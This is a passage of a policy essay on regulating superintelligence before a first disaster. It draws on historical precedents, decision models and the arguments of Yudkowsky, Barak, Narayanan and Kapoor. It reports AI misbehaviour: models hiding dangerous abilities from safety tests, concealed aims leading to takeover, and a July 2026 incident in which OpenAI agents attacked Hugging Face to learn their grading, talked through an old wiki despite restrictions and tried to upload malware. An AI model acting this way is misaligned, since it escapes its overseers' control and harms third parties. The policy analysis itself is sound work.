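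Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which removed much of the advantage of staying out.

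Opinions differ on how much the Antarctic discovery contributed to the agreement. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates left it out of the talks because nobody had yet explained it. About two weeks after the signing, scientists announced strong evidence that CFCs were to blame. But the delegates and their governments knew about the ozone loss, and it probably influenced them. Although the damage had already begun, the protocol came before it had caused any measurable illness in people.

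Governments tightened the rules repeatedly, every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and almost all production of the original chemicals has ended. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. It is easier to credit the rule here than in the other three cases, because chemists can calculate how much more chlorine the atmosphere would have held without it.

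Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund to help poorer ones comply. Industry also replaced many CFCs with chemicals that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

### Is early action a national habit?

The four cases are famous exceptions, so they cannot show how common early action is. One popular theory is that some governments are more cautious than others. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that the United States was generally stricter than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe had been stricter since.

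*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book edited by Jonathan Wiener and others, tested this claim on a random sample of risks. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues first published the method and results in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They collected every risk they could find on lists in the research literature, merged duplicates to get 2,878 risks, and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored a risk +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. A government that regulated first scored as the stricter one until the other caught up.

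The average over the whole period was 0.04 when the researchers gave more weight to the scores they trusted most, and −0.02 when they did not. Neither differs significantly from zero. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. Another 33 showed no difference throughout, although the researchers had found no information about regulation for 12 of those. The evidence suggested that Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after 1990, equivalent to between three and six of the 100 risks changing sides.

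*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) criticises Vogel for generalising from prominent cases. In its own case studies, Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease and tobacco. But its sample gives a minor risk as much weight as a huge one, so Vogel could be wrong about regulation in general and still right about the dangers that matter most.

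The study cannot show how often rules came before harm, because Hammitt and colleagues did not try to establish when people first learned of each risk or when it first hurt anyone. Two governments that were equally late would score the same as two that were equally early. The study does make national character a poor explanation for early action. Wiener and colleagues conclude that the causes are specific to each risk and include crises, public reactions and the institutions involved.

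### What the cases had in common

The four cases suggest five conditions that help governments act early. A few actors are easier to regulate than many, and agreement is easier to reach when others can check who is complying. Companies and armies resist less when they have little to lose. Warnings are more believable when the danger has already been demonstrated, and when scientists ask for rules on their own field. The table compares the cases with superintelligence.

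| Condition | Civilian reactors, 1954 | Recombinant DNA, 1975–76 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | CFCs, 1987 | Superintelligence, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes: five companies or groups had plans by August 1955 | Fairly few: a close network, much of it publicly funded | Yes: a handful of armies | Yes: a small number of large producers | Yes, for now, but in rival countries |
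| Checkable compliance | Yes: large, fixed sites | Partly: laboratories largely policed themselves | Poor: no inspections | Yes: production records and air samples | Partly: data centres are visible, but a model's abilities are harder to check |
| Modest commercial or military value | Little early profit, but great prestige for the state | Yes, at first | Yes | No, but substitutes were within reach | No: potentially enormous |
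| Earlier demonstration of the danger | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Chalk River | None from the technique itself | Accidental eye injuries | Measured ozone loss | Break-ins by less capable systems |
| Scientists who asked for rules | Some, who wanted civilian control of atomic energy | Yes, and they paused their own work | Yes, including eye specialists | Yes, from 1974 | Some, while others doubt the danger |

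None of the four cases fully met every condition, so a government need not wait until all the conditions are met. But governments acted in all four, so these cases cannot show how often the same conditions were not enough to prompt action.

The most encouraging comparison for superintelligence is how few actors governments would need to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates only five to ten companies. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips depend on one to three firms, whereas each type of equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His argument assumes that the best models will keep needing huge amounts of computation in a few places. He accepts that it would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites.

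An inspector can measure CFCs in a tank, but compliance with rules on artificial intelligence is harder to check, partly because AI is hard to define. Parson lists it among the technologies too loosely defined to regulate easily. A rule for such a technology can catch harmless work and miss dangerous work, and researchers can change their methods to avoid it, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

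Superintelligence differs most clearly from recombinant DNA and blinding lasers in its value. Biologists could put off a few experiments, and armies could give up a weapon they hardly needed, but the companies that hope to build superintelligence expect it to transform the economy. Nuclear power is the closest match, because international rivalry made governments want it badly. Early regulation of nuclear power survived that pressure, but for its first two decades the regulator tended to give way when safety questions threatened to delay construction.

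The nuclear companies also depended on the government, because they could not legally build a reactor until Congress let them and the government owned the fuel. AI developers started without asking permission, so a licence would now restrict an existing industry, as the drug law did in 1938. As a substitute for the government's control of uranium, Belfield suggests letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight.

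## Why might the first disaster be one that cannot be afforded?

Commercial aviation became safe largely because investigators could study each crash while other aircraft kept flying. The main argument for regulating superintelligence early is that its first serious failure might leave nobody able to study what went wrong.

People usually deal with a new danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of his examples was a superintelligence whose makers gave it the wrong goals by mistake.

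Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the development of AI into "Before" and "After". Before, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, explains that developers can test their methods safely only Before, but the methods have to work After. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

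The argument has five steps:

1. People can learn from an accident only if it is survivable, visible, traceable to a cause and correctable in time.
2. An AI system more capable than its overseers could break each of these conditions.
3. Tests on weaker systems cannot reliably show how the more capable one will behave.
4. The first disaster caused by a superintelligence may therefore come without a usable warning and leave nobody able to write a rule afterwards.
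5. A duty that applies earlier is worth having if it lowers the chance of that disaster by enough to cover its cost.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare objects that their conclusion depends on three questions they do not settle: how hard it is to align an AI system (make it pursue the goals people intend), whether a misaligned system would overpower humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. But readers who find the book far too confident can still accept the case for early rules, because it requires only a realistic chance of an unsurvivable first disaster.

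### What people need in order to learn from an accident

The elixir disaster of 1937 met all four conditions, because the country survived it, doctors noticed the deaths, and officials could identify the poison and recover the stock. The damage from CFCs was much harder to see, and governments had time to act only because the damage built up slowly.

Engineers can also make things safe without having an accident first. American reactors had containment buildings before any of the country's power stations melted down. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers occasionally get something right on the first try, such as space probes, but they say this takes robust tools and a strong predictive theory, and that AI research lacks both.

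Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that good test results would be enough. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries, yet it would fail badly for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Almost the only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. To refuse permission for such a flight, a regulator who knew only Newton's theory would have had to give that error more weight than centuries of successful predictions. The two think a realistic regulator probably could not do this, which is partly why they want the world to stop building such AI systems. If they are right, their argument supports a ban better than a licence.

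### How a more capable system could break the conditions

A disaster is survivable if enough people and institutions remain to respond. A superintelligence could leave too few by overpowering humanity, or by failing after everyone had come to rely on it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects much of the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yet he agrees that if AI models were deeply integrated into infrastructure and all suddenly acted maliciously, the damage could quite possibly be extinction-level. He disagrees mainly about whether people would see it coming.

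The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns that a sufficiently advanced model could recognise a safety test and hide a dangerous ability, and cites early signs of such behaviour. Dangerous abilities can also first appear after release, when other people give a model new tools or train it further.

Tracing an accident to its cause is difficult because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody fully understands the vast set of numbers that training produces. Barak replies that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, and people still use it and shape it. But an engineer who finds a flaw in Windows can usually point to the faulty code. AI developers can often train away an unwanted behaviour without knowing why it arose, so they have less reason to trust that the fix will work in new conditions.

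Correcting a mistake in time may be impossible even with today's models. The FDA could collect bottles of elixir from pharmacies, but a developer cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied it. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Meta's LLaMA model spread beyond its intended users in this way. Removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200. Habits can be just as hard to reverse. A school system that rebuilt its teaching around chatbots might be unable to go back after learning that they harmed pupils.

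### Would early failures give fair warning?

Some failures would be sudden, such as the release of an engineered virus or an attack by an AI system that had concealed its aims, and others would be gradual. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and a slow, irrevocable loss of what people value a "whimper". A society that gradually handed its decisions to AI systems would have more time to react, but each step might look tolerable and have several plausible causes. No single measurement would show that people were losing control of their institutions, the way ozone measurements showed that CFCs were doing harm.

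Barak expects AI abilities to grow continuously. One model might match a leading human hacker, a later one a top hacking team, and a still later one the hackers of a powerful state. If models tended to deceive people and pursue their own aims, he thinks this would show up in smaller failures well before any model could kill everyone. For no such failures to appear, a model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He concludes that people would have "more than one chance" and would fail only by missing many of them.

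One commenter on his post replies that continuous progress does not remove the difficulty, because developers still have to apply what they learned when they could observe failures to conditions where "failure kills the observer". Another commenter supposes that models above one level of ability can reliably hide their aims, and that models above a much higher level could take over. Researchers could then study only the models too weak to hide their aims, and those might differ from the dangerous ones in the ways that matter.

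One commenter objects that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so changed conditions alone do not prove that a method will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think a change in an AI's power is different. They compare it to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. He may behave well while the townspeople can stop him, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

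Barak makes the stronger case, that there will be warnings. One came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and everyone survived. But such warnings may not help lawmakers. After the four American disasters described earlier, Congress took between about eight and 26 months to pass a law. If AI systems help to build their successors, and go from causing repairable damage to causing irreparable damage in less time than that, the irreparable damage could come before Congress passed a law, even if engineers had learned from the early failures.

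Lawmakers may also draw the wrong lesson from an early disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on the book's website, argues that a clear disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker AI, because "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Lawmakers might write a rule against only the weaker system's mistakes. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that people would probably dismiss a model that occasionally wrote insecure code, and that only a model with impressive abilities and plainly hostile behaviour would persuade them. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response.

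Even if Barak is right, somebody has to notice the early failures and study them before the next model arrives, which is a reason to require companies to report them.

### How much a rule must achieve

Suppose that a safe outcome is worth 100 units, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and a safety rule costs 2 whatever happens. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without the rule. The expected value of having no rule is then:

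100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

If the rule lowers the chance by *d*, the expected value becomes 100 − 1,100(*p* − *d*) − 2. The rule raises the expected value when 1,100*d* is greater than 2, so *d* must exceed 2/1,100. That is about 0.18 percentage points, or one chance in 550.

Because *p* cancels out, two people who disagree greatly about the danger can still agree on the rule if both think it would remove that much risk. But a rule cannot remove more risk than there is, so somebody who puts the danger at 0.1% should reject this rule even if it worked perfectly. Somebody who puts it at 10% should accept the rule if it removed a fiftieth of the danger.

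The result is sensitive to how much the rule reduces the benefits. If delay destroyed a fifth of them, the loss would be 20, and the rule would have to lower the risk by about 1.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. A rule that drove the work to a less careful country could even raise the risk, and it would then not be worthwhile even if it left the benefits intact.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran President Obama's regulatory review office, recommends break-even calculations when officials know only a range of possible outcomes. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and would bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. It should go ahead even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall. The method fails when the possible costs and benefits both range from nothing to enormous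 sums, which is how some people see superintelligence.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be valuable because it lets people learn before they decide, especially when the decision cannot be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for projects that permanently destroy a natural area. Suppose a dam would be worth 20 but would flood a canyon that is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 30. Building now gains 5 on average, which is the dam's 20 minus the canyon's average value of 15. If the planners could wait to learn the canyon's value, they would build only if it was worthless, and gain 10 on average. They should therefore wait unless the delay costs more than 5.

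Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This reasoning can support restrictions on a new technology. For AI, it could mean paying now for inspectors and a reliable way to shut models down, even if nobody ever needs them.

"Wait and see" can also mean letting the technology spread and writing the rules after something goes wrong. Whether that is wise depends on whether the first failure is survivable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case a failure will happen unless a rule prevents it. A survivable failure causes a loss of 10, after which the government spends 2 on a rule that works. An unsurvivable one causes a loss of 1,100, the gap between safety and catastrophe in the earlier example.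 Acting now also means spending 2, but because officials know less, their rule has only an even chance of preventing the failure. If *u* is the chance that the first failure is unsurvivable, the expected loss is 0.1 × [1,100*u* + 12(1 − *u*)] from waiting, and 2 plus half that amount from acting now.

| Chance that the first failure is unsurvivable | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from acting now | Advantage of waiting |
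|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 5.3 | −1.3 |
| 20% | 23.0 | 13.5 | −9.5 |

Waiting is better when every failure is survivable, as was roughly the case with medicines. That advantage disappears when *u* reaches about 2.6%, even though the early rule fails half the time. The example also favors waiting by assuming that the government always learns the right lesson from a survivable failure. But an early rule could do harm that the example leaves out, and all the numbers are made up.

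### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology if it learns about the danger over time. Each sector of their economy uses an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not bring a disaster. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's power. A sector should adopt, in the simplest version, when:

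*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the sector's gain from using the new technology, with quality *N*, instead of the old one, with quality *O*. On the right, *μ* is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is what a trapped sector would lose over the whole future. This loss is the old technology's output plus any damage, *δ*, in excess of the new technology's output, discounted at the rate *ρ* and adjusted for the two technologies' growth rates.

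In one example from the model, people start out believing there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors could not then switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident, and after 20 such years their belief falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year against 2% for the old one, adoption should take about 40 years to complete. At 3.8% it should take almost 60. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters less when people will be rich anyway.

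Companies would adopt a dangerous technology sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. They could also start with the wrong uses, since the most harmful ones may be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by sector, or a ban on the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model assumes that people weigh a risk only by its average loss, and that they learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could instead teach people how to use it safely, and that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse. Their model also covers the spread of a technology that already exists, so it supports a staged rollout more directly than a ban on building superintelligence.

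The assumption about learning is the hardest to apply to superintelligence. The model assumes the disaster is equally likely in any year, so a year without one is reassuring. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the worst disaster cannot happen until a system becomes capable enough, and a decade without disaster from weaker systems would be little evidence about that risk.

### Precaution against the worst case

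Sunstein has also proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle for cases in which nobody can estimate the odds. It calls for special precautions when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons for it in a 2006 article: people sometimes fail to grasp how much a catastrophic loss matters, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability.

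The principle draws on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought this rule made most sense when nobody can reliably estimate the odds, the chooser cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options include outcomes that hardly anyone could accept. A ban on superintelligence may satisfy the conditions about odds and outcomes, but anyone who expects the technology to cure diseases cares a great deal about the gains. Sunstein makes this objection himself, saying that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A testing rule that gave up little of those gains would fit Rawls's conditions much better.

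Sunstein sets other limits on maximin. He thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds, since they can often say at least that a risk lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who adapted Rawls's argument to environmental policy, would apply it only to "realistic" threats, but which threats are realistic has proved hard to judge. Earlier writers offered nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good cases for maximin, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

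A broader principle, that society should avoid anything that might cause harm, gives no guidance. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that such a rule "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because doing nothing also carries risks.

### Why tiny invented probabilities prove nothing

Extinction is so bad that multiplying its harm by almost any probability gives a large number. Suppose somebody sets that harm at a billion units and claims that a rule would make extinction less likely by one chance in 100 million. The expected benefit is 10 units, five times the 2 units of harm the rule does in other ways. An opponent can just as easily claim that the rule would make extinction more likely by the same amount, by helping a reckless rival. The rule would then do 12 units of expected harm. Neither has offered any evidence, so both results rest on unsupported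 assumptions.

The same method would justify spending money to prevent any disaster somebody could imagine. Sunstein asks readers to picture a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown likelihood. If it paid whatever was needed to rule out every one, it would soon have no money left for anything else, including real dangers.

The case for early rules on superintelligence does not have to rely on numerical estimates of the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, and they doubled it to allow for lesser misuses. Such surveys only collect opinions, though they show that the concern is not confined to a few eccentrics. Better evidence would show whether models hide abilities during tests, whether a fix to one model still works on its successors, and whether a given rule would have caught a specific failure.

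Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk at the time, although it later proved physically impossible. Hans Bethe and his colleagues settled the matter by calculating how quickly burning air would lose energy, and found that the reaction would die out. Nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

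## What are the strongest reasons not to regulate early?

Many critics of early regulation argue that if nobody can calculate how dangerous a superintelligence would be, it is hard to know which rules would make it safer. Others think the danger is imaginary, or that it is real but governments would do more damage by trying to prevent it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a government could have pushed car makers towards almost any engine or fuel, but it had no reason to worry about smog. By the 1950s, when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog in Los Angeles to car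 exhausts, the city could hardly function without cars.

Legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and negotiators had to add them.

Parson replies in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the dilemma is often milder than it sounds, because new technologies tend to do harm in familiar ways. A regulator doesn't need to understand a new factory process to know that the mercury leaving its chimney is poisonous. The dilemma is worst when the harm works in an unfamiliar way or depends on how people later choose to use the technology, and both are true of superintelligence.

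For hard cases like these, Parson suggests that officials investigate speculative dangers before anyone has proved them, by mapping how harm could happen and asking how people might want to use a new ability. He also proposes that governments act earlier, even on research, and accept that some controls will turn out too strict, provided officials can loosen, tighten or redirect them as they learn. He would have legislators let expert bodies make more of the decisions, including some about what a rule covers.

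He admits that this would move power from elected politicians to technical staff, and that companies would need a way to challenge decisions. But he thinks the alternative can be worse. Gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200 when he wrote, and once thousands of hobbyists own one, a government can do little about it.

Adjustable rules are the best way to regulate when we know little, but statutes are harder to change than agency guidelines. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which insured the nuclear industry against accident claims, to last ten years, and it is still in force. Adjustment did work for recombinant DNA, where the NIH began relaxing its guidelines two years after issuing them, but the NIH could do that without asking Congress, and no industry had grown up around the guidelines.

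### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people who want early rules for superintelligence misunderstand AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world slowly. A better model changes the economy only after companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, until they redesigned their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of work hours.

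Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI abilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but not that greater ability necessarily brings greater power. People decide what an AI system may touch, and they can audit it, monitor it, limit its access and build in automatic shutdowns. A person with AI tools is also much more capable than one without them. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving to charity does not count as acting against one's interests, so an AI model that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute the second prediction.

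"AI as Normal Technology" argues against restricting who may build powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. The paper calls this approach nonproliferation. When many services depend on a few permitted models, one flaw can affect them all, as it did when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper favours resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Against fake emails written by AI, for example, it recommends better spam filters and browser security, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it will be used for marketing or fraud.

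The economic evidence so far mostly supports them. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades when he spoke to Mounk that year in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

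People close to the technology report that the models themselves are changing much faster. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He expects forthcoming models to automate AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also that they might not. Both sides could be right for now, since models can improve quickly while offices change slowly. But slow change in offices is reassuring only if models can't do serious harm until offices adopt them.

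The 2025 essay argued that no organisation would let an AI system near important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested that assumption. Without anyone having decided to trust them, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack to find out how OpenAI was grading them on a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, because its abilities are so uneven.

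They believe their larger claim still holds. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and they were bad at hiding what they had done. That fits Barak's expectation that small failures will come before large ones, but it is weak confirmation because people only know about the incidents that somebody noticed.

The admission about development matters most for law, because if the danger came only from use, a government could leave laboratories alone and regulate hospitals, banks and power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor, the leading critics of the superintelligence argument, now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves. They still reject licences and nonproliferation, but they support some legal duties on developers before any catastrophe has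 happened.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the reasoning. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a slow start is compatible with almost any outcome. The reply still suggests that the policy conclusions may be correct, since slowing down defenders while attackers speed up would be dangerous.

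### Is there anything to regulate?

Some critics go much further. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He thinks it is many technical innovations away, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will invent the missing pieces, which he calls a futurist idea from the 1960s that lets them avoid discussing the engineering. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI was "a made-up risk" from science fiction, comparable to hostile aliens landing tomorrow.

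Kaplan's comparison with aliens leaves out that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, while nobody is trying to bring aliens here. Newport's argument is harder to dismiss, but it weakens one of the usual complaints about a ban. Banning something nobody can build would do very little harm, as long as the definition excluded ordinary software, which the one in the Sanders bill might not do.

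Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument more carefully. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Astronomers could observe the asteroid freely, but much of the equivalent evidence about AI is inside a few companies. Even someone who suspects that the risk is zero therefore has a reason to want a law that lets outsiders examine the models.

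### Proof before rules

The economist Broughel argues in *Rules for Robots* that before a government regulates, it should have evidence that the problem exists and that the remedy would work. He thinks most proposals to license advanced AI or set up an international agency for it offer neither. He calls this "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase that William Reilly, who once ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, used to describe bad rule-making. A rule's costs begin at once, and if the legislature is wrong about the danger, the rule brings no benefit.

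Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates cannot fill the gap. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of millions of others, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection also applies to the break-even calculation in the previous section, which still needs an estimate of how much a rule would reduce the danger. But waiting is also a choice made under this uncertainty, so the lack of good estimates does not favour it.

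The demand for proof became a political slogan in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Transformer, an AI news site, reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" around the bill, many of them from people who already doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. The implication was that legislators should not act on such risks until someone had proved them.

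In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect certain risks. They compare the rhetoric about evidence to that of the tobacco industry in about 1965 and the fossil fuel industry in about 1985. The comparison is only partly fair. Tobacco companies did use doubt deliberately, and a Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969 that doubt was "our product". But by 1965 the companies were denying strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence about superintelligence looks thin even to people with no financial stake in it.

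Their better argument is about who produces the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* points to systematic biases in what the AI community chooses to study, and concludes that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks. A company that runs the tests and keeps the records can decide how much others learn. After the July attack, for instance, the details of many other incidents did not surface until late August and September. In one, OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to talk to each other despite restrictions, and in another they had tried to upload malicious software to a public repository.

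Political pressure can also bias how people interpret the available evidence. Parson describes research on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found that when nobody knows how many fish a stock can lose, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate. Boats therefore overfish even where the law forbids it. An AI company that has already invested billions of dollars has at least as much reason as a fishing fleet to prefer the optimistic estimate.

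The two camps are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan wrote with 19 other researchers, argues that evidence should guide AI policy and warns that this is far from inevitable. He and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking" policies, such as transparency requirements, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. People who want proof before regulation have little reason to oppose laws that help produce it. The remaining dispute is about dangers that only a disaster could prove, for which better reporting may never be enough.

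### The cost of waiting

Precaution also harms people. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, lists lost products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs among the hidden harms of blocking new technologies. He also includes lost learning, because engineers improve a technology through trial and error. On this view, American regulation stopped nuclear power and advanced aviation from getting cheaper and better with practice. Blocking a technology could also increase the risk of human extinction, if it would have helped people survive another threat.

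Bostrom made the most striking version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), although his 2002 paper had warned against learning about existential risks by trial and error. He considers only the interests of people now alive. About 60 million of them will die this year and the rest will die later, but a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

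Some invented figures show why this argument is powerful. Suppose a successful superintelligence would give everyone 1,000 healthy years and a failed one would kill everyone. If the chance of failure is *p*, a woman with 40 years left to live gains on average from building it when 1,000(1 − *p*) is more than 40, or when *p* is below 96%.

But hardly anyone proposes to wait for ever, so the useful comparison is between building it now and building it a year from now. Let *m* be her chance of dying during that year, and *d* the amount by which another year of safety work would lower the risk. Ignoring the extra year of ordinary life, she should prefer to wait if:

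(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*

So *d* must exceed *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). The world average for *m* is about 0.75%. With *p* at 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For somebody aged about 80, whose chance of dying within the year is closer to 5%, it would have to cut the risk by 4.7 points. Old and sick people therefore have good reason to object to delay, while most others should accept a year's wait that reduced the risk even modestly.

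Bostrom's conclusion leaves more room for regulation than his premise suggests. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before its full use, when safety researchers could study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Somebody would need the legal power to order a well-timed pause, and a legislature would have to grant that power beforehand.

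The argument also depends on counting only people now alive. Anyone who cares about future generations, or about humanity continuing, will accept much less risk. Not every cure needs a superintelligence, so a government could restrict the most general systems and still allow specialised tools for finding drugs.

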